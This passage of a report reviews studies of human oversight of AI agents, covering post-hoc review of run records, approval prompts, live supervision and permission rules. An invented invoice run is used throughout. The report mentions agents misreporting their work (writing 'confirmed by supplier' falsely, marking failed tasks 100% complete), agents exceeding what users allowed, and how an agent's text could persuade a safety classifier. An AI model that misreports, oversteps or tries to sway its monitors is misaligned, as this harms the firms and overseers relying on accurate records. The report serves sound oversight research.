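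Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. They had marked up the records by hand and deliberately followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly wrote that it had met it. This repeated the agent's account in a more official-looking form. In the invented invoice run, a requirement to confirm any change of bank details would have got a green tick because the agent had typed "confirmed by supplier" into the reason field.

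### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants in the study of summaries accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Another thought it logical that the agent had visited the right website and looked in its directory.

They may well have been right about the process. A sensible plan makes a right answer more likely, but the answer also depends on how the agent carries out each step. If a plan has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, then about 40% of the answers will be wrong despite the reasonable plan. A reviewer who checks only the plan cannot tell which answers are wrong.

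This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since it showed the order of the steps clearly but left out most of what happened within them. One participant said it would reveal an error only if a step rested on a wrong assumption. But participants who had the list of requirements or the citations, which left out the process, complained that they could not tell where they were in the run. An early mistake was also harder to recognize when the summary presented events out of order.

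Other participants accepted the answer because they saw a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, sometimes without opening them all. In the final study, people tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed the error elsewhere.

A record of actions also does little to help reviewers identify actions the agent should have taken but did not. Every participant in the final study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, but it was hard to know what a more thorough search would have found. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The Northgate payment presents the same difficulty, because each step follows naturally from the one before and the fault is that nobody made a phone call.

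Checking the output alone works even less well. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 18 to 32 who used agents at least weekly judged completed office tasks, such as screening CVs and filing customer reviews. Every run contained an error, either in what the agent did or in the instructions it had received. Participants recognized that the task had failed in 7 of 23 sessions when they had the conversation, a progress checklist and the output. They recognized it in 15 of 23 when they also had a graph of the agent's steps, which they could open to see the inputs and outputs.

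How participants checked the run seems to have mattered a great deal. They caught one error in the ten sessions in which they inspected only the output, and 17 in the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the instructions and the finished spreadsheet. One participant who missed an error had counted three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, seen that one entry read "fit", and assumed that all was well. However, participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may also have been more careful in other ways.

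The kind of error probably explains part of why a graph helped here when a flowchart did so badly in the web study. One of the office tasks required three spreadsheets and the agent had filled only two, so the graph was visibly missing a branch, and all five people who saw it judged the run correctly. In the CV task, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. That error didn't change the shape of the graph, and correct verdicts rose only from two of six to three of six. Wu and colleagues also included no successful runs, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better judges.

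### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Programmers now do this kind of review daily, because coding agents hand them finished work that usually runs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work through six short Python programming tasks with such an agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it wrote code that visibly failed a set of automatic checks, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing the work over, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

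Participants found and repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. In one, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants repaired this defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room into a single booking, and only 1 of 12 participants repaired it. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

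A useful check in the billing task would be to enter a charge followed by an equal refund. This should leave a balance of zero, and anyone who tried it would see that it didn't. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the fault.

Dissanayake and colleagues sorted the 43 failures by how far each participant got. In six cases, people relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, they also made general checks that were not specific to the task, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but did not fix it. Most participants who failed had thus made some effort to check, but had not worked out what to look for.

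A reviewer of action records usually flags bad runs for someone else to repair. By that standard, the four people who recognized a defect without fixing it also succeeded, which raises the hit rate to 32 of 71, or 45%.

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of their silent defects. The six who called themselves beginners resolved 17% (two defects), the 23 intermediates 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57% (eight defects). The trend is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the beginner and advanced groups are tiny. Participants with more experience delegating work to agents were not detectably better at finding the mistakes.

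Confidence also did not help separate good verdicts from bad ones. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rechecking only the verdicts that reviewers felt unsure about would have missed most of these failures. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. However, some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference does not mean that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the remaining defects.

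A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect immediately followed a task that had failed its checks, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, and they regard it as suggestive. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for routine review, where hundreds of good runs may separate one obvious failure from the next.

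The results were more hopeful in the second half of the experiment. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been right, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Airport screeners get similar feedback from planted images of weapons. But every participant received the feedback, so the improvement might instead be due to practice alone or to suspicion. One participant began to suspect a trap in the questions after failing a task that had seemed to go well.

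Unlike the web study, this experiment yields no false-alarm rate, because the published results do not show how often people "corrected" code that was already sound. Participants could also run and test the product they were examining, whereas an accounts-payable manager can't rerun last Friday's payment with different inputs.

### How far the results apply to compliance officers

There is no known experiment in which compliance officers, auditors or lawyers judged finished agent runs, although an accounting or law journal may have published one. Some small studies of software for viewing records have included people with little technical training, but the participants did not have to decide whether a run was acceptable. The five participants in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), some with only basic knowledge of computing, searched for patterns such as a command repeated 20 times. The eight in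 *AgentGUI* (2026) looked up facts about a run.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment with 248 online workers, comes closest to testing lay reviewers. It used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for everyday tasks such as paying a credit-card bill or booking a flight. For 63 of the participants, the agent planned and acted entirely by itself, and they then said whether they trusted it to have produced a correct outcome. One task required two currency trades and the agent always made only one, but only 48% of these participants distrusted the outcome. About 10% distrusted the outcome of the flight booking, which the agent nearly always got right. The question was about whether the process "can provide a correct outcome", so some people may have been judging the agent in general. Across the whole experiment, participants with more experience of automatic assistants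 were slightly worse at judging outcomes.

*EduPanel* (2026) had subject experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were four points off. They were judging outputs, though, and had no record of actions to read.

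| Experiment | People who judged | Bad results caught | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary record | 12 technology-firm employees | 54% | 8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 programmers | 45% (39% repaired) | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, without the graph | 20 regular users of agents | 30% | No good results shown |
| He and colleagues, currency and flight tasks | 63 online workers | 48% | About 10% |
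| *EduPanel* | Experts rating teaching videos | 44% | 10% |

Where both rates are available, they imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 to 1.5, compared with the 1.9 assumed for the invented firm. If that firm's reviewers performed like the technology workers with the ordinary record, they would catch 11 of the week's 20 bad runs and flag about 830 good ones. Only 1.3% of the runs they flagged would be bad. The rates may be similar partly because researchers choose errors that are neither obvious nor impossible to find, which pushes any hit rate towards the middle.

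Several features of the experiments probably made review easier than it would be at work. At least a third of the results that people judged were wrong, and participants knew they were being tested. The technology workers could also search the web, and many of them redid the task themselves. That works well for checking an aquarium price, but a firm that redid every run would gain little from using the agent. But nobody stood to lose money or a job over a wrong verdict, and one of the programmers admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, so a compliance officer who has to sign for the result may try harder.

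Non-specialists very probably make the same mistake of trusting a reasonable process. The web tasks required no programming, and the people who made the mistake already knew something about agents, so there is no obvious reason why people who knew less would avoid it. Technical knowledge did not reliably protect people in a much larger experiment either. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them during a live task, and that technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios.

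The effect of programming skill is harder to apply to other kinds of work. The work under review was programming, so the advanced programmers were experts in its subject. For a run that pays invoices, the corresponding expert is someone who knows how invoices should be paid. She knows what to look for, and most of the programmers' failures began with not knowing that. A specialist in machine learning with no experience of accounts might be the beginner in that case. Compliance officers, who mostly can't program, therefore won't necessarily perform like the beginners.

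This argument assumes that she can read the record. Her results could resemble those of the advanced programmers if the display is in plain language, and those of the beginners if it is a raw log. Nobody has tested this, and the results from experts who rated teaching videos are a reason not to expect too much from subject knowledge alone.

Compliance officers may have another advantage, because they often judge against a written rule. Many participants in the web study had no fixed idea of a correct result. One was content with five of the six recipes, and people who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day disagreed about which price to use. A clear rule can remove much of this uncertainty. In *PROBE* (2026), two people separately judged whether agents had broken certain written policies, including one about mentioning an upgrade, and disagreed on only 1 of 208 judgements. But both had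 helped write the paper and knew the policies well, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators found compliance with policy hard to judge in simulated customer-service conversations. A compliance officer may do better when the rule concerns something she can see in the record, such as an approval, than when it calls for interpretation.

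An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give payment records to accounts staff and to engineers, with some of each group reading a raw log and the rest a plain-language version. They could include enough acceptable runs to measure false alarms. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes a further test, not yet carried out, that would suit auditors especially well. The tester plants known violations in complete records, deletes some fields, and scores whether people recognize that the remaining record is not enough to tell whether a violation occurred.

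## Approval prompts and live supervision of agents

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. A prompt at step 9 of the invoice run would have given someone a chance to stop the change of Northgate's bank details while the 48,000 dollars was still in the firm's account. A reviewer who reads the record afterwards can only try to recover the money. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026 asked for such approvals. People can also watch an agent work and interrupt it, or write rules beforehand about what it may do. Researchers have tested all three methods, in one case with people from outside the software industry.

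### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports the largest known test of approval prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's proposed commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

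They refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier it wanted to use in place of prompts. This classifier is a separate language model that checks each action before it runs and blocks it if the risk seems too high. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
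| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If people and software had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6, so some of those commands were probably hard for both to catch. Human reviewers may therefore catch fewer of the commands that a firm's software misses than the firm hopes.

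According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Human reviewers rarely have this advantage. The engineers removed the agent's own text so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by writing that the user had already agreed. They removed tool results because those may contain an attacker's instructions. When they put both back, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases. In the invoice run, it would have seen a request to pay invoices followed by a change of bank account, without the agent's remark that Northgate had moved banks. It would still have seen the words "confirmed by supplier", because the agent put them in a tool call parameter.

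The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the sessions with many prompts belonged to people who clicked through them quickly, part of the decline would reflect those people's habits rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

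Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognizing danger or just more willing to approve everything. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for reviewers of finished work in the experiments described earlier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's own staff. Combined with its 89% detection rate, that would give it a d′ of about 3.9. The 0.8 and 3.9 are rough estimates because each combines rates from different settings.

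The testers had no stake in the code, and programmers whose own files were at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the manual review it replaces, and the dangerous commands in the test may have favored the classifier. The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. An earlier version missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even so, these weaknesses do not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

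Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

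The commands also required technical knowledge, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a compliance officer would judge a payment. Even a programmer may not be able to judge a command from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, people had let agents act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs a script whose contents the prompt does not display.

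### Commands and plans

People who use Claude Code accept 97% of its prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. A high approval rate alone can't establish that, but the experiment makes it more plausible, because people there approved most of the dangerous commands too. The 97% also excludes prompts that users have switched off. About 62% of users have at some point turned off either all prompts or those for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off.

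Users may scrutinize a plan more closely than a command because it usually comes before the work has started, is written in ordinary language, and concerns choices on which they have an opinion. Rejecting a plan only requires revising it, while refusing a command halts work already under way. These would be good reasons to ask people about plans instead of commands.

But some users will have rejected a sound plan because they preferred another approach or wanted to add a detail, so a rejection doesn't always mean the user found an error. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful or have harder tasks. The published rates fit any of these explanations. Anthropic could help distinguish between them by putting a dangerous step into some plans and counting how many people object to it.

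In a smaller experiment, reported in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not improve people's success in correcting visible problematic actions to the same extent. Whether people stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they realized a decision was needed.

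An approved plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which errors can enter when the agent turns a goal into a plan or the plan into actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews with 17 experienced developers as evidence that developers take the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But the study that conducted those interviews, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), reports that the developers oversaw agents at every stage, from setting limits and planning jointly to monitoring the run and reviewing the result.

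In the invoice run, the plan might have been to match each invoice, update the supplier's record and pay. A careful manager could reasonably have approved that. The fraudulent email did not appear until step 8, so she could not have detected the fraud from the plan.

### Watching the agent's chosen path

Someone who watches the run itself would at least see the email arrive. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of supervision with 22 people and 16 imitation websites for shopping, social media and video. Each site contained one manipulative feature, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an extra item added to the basket without asking. Participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight done by Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The researchers kept the runs identical by showing recordings of Operator at work, which participants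 could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

On average across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in only 10. In four tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and in two, participants did worse as overseers. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are very uncertain.

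Operator may account for much of the higher average. In an earlier part of the study, it had avoided the manipulation in 11 of the tasks without help, and people who oversaw those tasks avoided it 98% of the time. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do. Overseers avoided the manipulation in only 54% of those cases, though this was still better than the 33% for people working alone. On one of the five sites, which wrongly implied that visitors had to register before posting, only a quarter of the overseers avoided the manipulation.

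Participants also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not noticed. This caution may be sensible, but every site in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't measure how often it would have stopped a harmless run.

Supervisors were slightly less aware of the manipulation than people who did the task themselves, saying they had noticed nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which a supervisor focuses on the path the agent has chosen and overlooks everything else. Someone choosing a product has to compare several and so looks at the rest of the page, whereas a supervisor only has to decide whether the agent's choice is acceptable, which she can often do without looking further.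 One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the bin bags that Operator had picked, then went back to the site and realized that they might be too small.

The display probably made this worse. It put Operator's written plan beside a view of its actions, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made certain choices, which left them less attention for judging the website.

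Tunnelling probably makes omissions even harder to notice, because a step the agent skipped, such as the phone call to Northgate, is never on the agent's path.

### Rules that people write in advance

Supervisors would have less to watch if they could settle some decisions beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US adults who worked outside the software industry. Although they had no particular expertise in compliance, their lack of technical background makes them more like non-specialist reviewers than the participants in most of the other experiments.

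Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of email and travel tasks. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient, data or amount of money involved.

One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

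| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Excessive actions stopped | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group that decided on every action stopped 60% of the excessive actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. These rates nearly match those assumed for the reviewers at the invented firm and are far better than those of Anthropic's testers. The plain-language prompts may have helped. But participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for excessive actions, and needed to know only what the assistant had been asked to do. At work, bad actions would be much rarer and the rules more complicated.

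The model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had instead blocked all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped every excessive action, along with three necessary ones.

The group with rules did worst. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It was also about 15 points lower than the second group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

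The rules failed mainly because most of them only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 excessive actions, and participants approved 133. Only 15 excessive actions ran because of an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have stopped two excessive actions and no necessary ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up, so "ask" may have seemed the cautious option. The rules also didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

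Selection may explain part of the 67% approval rate, since the people most likely to refuse an action may have already forbidden it, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But selection cannot explain the overall result, because the 40% in the table includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Yan's experiment does not show why these participants approved so much. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but they did not report more control than the other groups.

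A user's approval may mean that an action is no longer excessive. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and it would be odd to call that a failure of oversight. Excluding the phone call, the group that decided on everything stopped 68% of the excessive actions. But participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts for excessive actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. The argument that approval makes an action acceptable also has little force for a firm. A user may change her mind about her own bank statements, but an unverified change of bank details still violates the firm's policy if an employee approves it.

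### Approval fatigue and irreversible actions

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think that a person who has to pursue her own goal and police an agent at the same time soon stops paying attention to the prompts she approves. This approval fatigue is similar to what happens in other jobs when people receive too many alerts. She also gets less practice at the work the agent has taken over, which makes it harder for her to recognize a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in.

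They also fear that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Tired supervisors would approve these more readily, and the next round of training would reward the same style, even if no developer intended it.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue within a session. The claim about lost skills relies mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the feedback loop is so far a prediction.

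Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. There is some evidence of adaptation, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Perhaps they had learned where trouble usually starts. But an interruption doesn't prove that anything was wrong, and the figures don't count the problems these users missed.

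Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, limiting what the agent may do without approval and grouping related changes so that a person can judge them together. They would also plant known errors, as in a seeded test, and give a supervisor who misses one a break or more training. Firms could assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work. At the manufacturer, someone other than the clerk who wants the invoices paid by Friday would then answer the prompts.

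Firms could also let software make most of the decisions. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues observed that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic made approval by a classifier, rather than by the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which many people who don't program use. The software returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

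Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable because a model has no access to what the user has not told it. A request to "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, and a better model would still lack that information. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that guards it. The classifier's errors support the point about missing information. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

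This suggests dividing the work differently between people and the classifier. The classifier was good at recognizing a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which people did badly. It had trouble working out what the user had meant, which the user is best placed to say. Prompts are therefore most useful for asking about intention or authority, when the person asked can answer.

Live approval is most useful when a mistake would be hard to repair. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. For easily reversed changes, a record and a later review may be enough. Participants in the study of manipulative websites were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search for information, but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. Anthropic, despite its confidence in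 the classifier, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even when fresh, Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so making prompts rarer will not be enough. The prompt also has to state the consequence in words the reviewer understands and show what the request is based on. At step 9, it might read, "Send all future Northgate payments to a new account? Source: one email, two days old. No phone confirmation on file." Where the firm already knows the answer, the software shouldn't ask. If the firm's policy forbids changing bank details without a call, the software can refuse the change until someone records one, so this check doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

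Asking for approval less often could free up time for the calls. Suppose each of the invented firm's 10,000 weekly runs produced two prompts. Answering them at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours a week, and ten seconds is hardly enough to check anything. If only changes of bank details required a person's approval and there were 40 of them a week, an employee could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. Ten minutes is long enough to phone Northgate on the number already on file, which would have exposed the fraud even if the employee had seen nothing odd in the request.

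## How well specialists read the same records

In the experiments on finished runs, reviewers caught about half of the bad results. How good that is depends on how many trained specialists would catch. The closest comparison comes from annotation studies, in which researchers read agent records carefully and label the errors, usually to build a test for software.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts on AI agents to read 184 failed runs by teams of agents and name the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people experienced in software engineering and log debugging mark every error in 148 records of web research and bug fixing.

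Two more recent papers give less detail about the readers. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 468 browser runs that an automatic scorer had marked as failures. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (November 2026) reported on 209 coding sessions, containing 9,381 actions, from an archive called AgentLogs. Their labels came from "contextual assistant review", a phrase they don't explain, so a person may not have assigned them.

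| Study | Who read the records | Time per record | Agreement | How they settled doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three experts on AI agents | About 27 minutes | Experts unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels | Discussion until all three were persuaded |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Four software specialists, then machine-learning researchers as checkers | 30 to 40 minutes, or about two hours with checking | Checkers changed about 5% of steps | Four rounds of checking |
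| Gan and colleagues | Not described | Not reported | Not reported | A second reviewer looked at the same evidence |
| Yan and colleagues | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Excluded the session |

The TRAIL records average 13 logged steps, about as many as the invented invoice run. If reviewers spent 30 minutes on each run, as the TRAIL annotators did, the invented firm would need 125 full-time reviewers for its 10,000 weekly runs, compared with 21 at five minutes each. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject a run should need less time than the annotators, who also had to classify every error and write down the evidence for it.

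### Noticing that something is wrong

A reviewer has to notice that something went wrong, find the step where it happened, and judge whether it matters. None of the four studies reports how often reviewers notice that something went wrong. Zhang and colleagues' experts knew that every run had failed, and Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs that the scorer had rejected. The TRAIL annotators found at least one error in 144 of their 148 records, which leaves only four clean records for measuring false alarms.

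Specialists found nearly six errors per record on average, so a reviewer who flagged every run containing an error would flag almost every run. Many errors are trivial. For example, one agent printed the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of the first 20 entries. A specialist could spot this quickly, but a compliance officer would gain nothing by flagging the run for it.

Gan and colleagues came closest to testing whether readers can tell a good result from a bad one. They concluded that in 47 of the 468 rejected runs (10%), the agent had done what the user asked. Typically it had given the right answer in a format the scorer didn't accept, or made a change that the scorer missed.

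They reached these verdicts by ranking the evidence. The state of the website came first, followed by screenshots from before and after each action, the results of executing the actions, and the final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never override the other evidence. This rule mattered because in 7 of the 102 failed runs they analysed in detail, the agent had recorded the task as 100% complete in its notes.

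However, Gan and colleagues did not review the 192 runs that the scorer had accepted, so their corrections could only raise the agents' scores. Nobody knows how many of the accepted runs were really failures, and an auditor would worry more about those than about successes wrongly marked as failures.

Much of this work requires no knowledge of machine learning. In one run, the agent was supposed to produce a sales report for February, but it entered the dates and stopped without running the report. Anyone who uses such reports could see that the agent hadn't produced one.

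### Finding the step where it went wrong

To identify the step that caused a failure, Zhang and colleagues' experts had to judge how the run would have gone without a given mistake. A mistake counted as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes met this test, the experts chose the earliest. In the invoice run, step 9 is decisive because leaving Northgate's account number unchanged at that step would have saved the money.

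But the underlying fault is that nobody made a phone call, and an omission has no step number. Gan and colleagues define the first consequential error as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing with the actions it has left. Readers using that definition could still disagree about whether the omission belongs to step 8, where the agent found the email, or step 9, where it acted on it.

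The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study often found that several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and had to decide which mistake was the most severe. The researchers concede that this choice was sometimes subjective.

Some of the difficulty is technical. A coding agent may run a test it expects to fail in order to find out what is broken, so a failed test in the record isn't necessarily an error. In one AgentLogs session, the agent reported that a software installation lacked a login step, although a file it had inspected contained that step. To catch this, a reader has to understand the file and connect it with a claim made elsewhere in a long record. Programming skill probably helps, as it did when people looked for silent defects in code. Even so, Yan and colleagues produced a complete sequence of labelled events for only 86 of the 209 sessions they reviewed. They dropped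 a session if an action or claim they could not settle left a gap in the sequence.

Readers may also have to look outside the record. When an agent failed to find a fact online, Zhang and colleagues' experts had to visit the websites to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This takes patience more than expertise. Deshpande and colleagues left out such checks, which would have taken even longer, so their annotators could label only errors visible in the record itself. Under those rules, an annotator might well have accepted the change to Northgate's bank account.

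### Judging whether it matters

The TRAIL annotators rated the impact of each error as low, medium or high. They gave the lowest rating to about 44% of the errors in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong format or an ignored instruction.

Specialists seem to disagree most when a label depends on the standard a reader applies. When checkers reviewed 63 of the TRAIL records, they most often changed labels for needlessly repeated tool calls and for statements the agent had no basis for. Two readers can both see that an agent ran the same search four times and still disagree about whether the fourth was excessive.

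A software specialist can estimate how an error affected the rest of the run, but how much it matters to a business depends on that business's circumstances. Paying Dale Office Supplies a day late would cost the manufacturer almost nothing, while the change at step 9 cost it 48,000 dollars, and either might take up one line of a log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the organizations that use agents know best which failures matter, because their industry, customers and regulators determine what counts as a failure. A compliance officer is therefore probably better equipped than the specialists to judge how much an error matters to the business.

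### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Deshpande and colleagues infer from the checking of those 63 records that their annotators agreed closely, since the checkers changed only 62 of 1,141 steps. But people can agree by chance, especially when most steps contain no error. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. About 29% of the steps in TRAIL contain an error. Two people who each flagged 29% of the steps at random would agree on about 59% of them. If every change by a checker counts as a disagreement about whether the step contained an error, the observed agreement is about 95% and kappa is about 0.87, which is still high.

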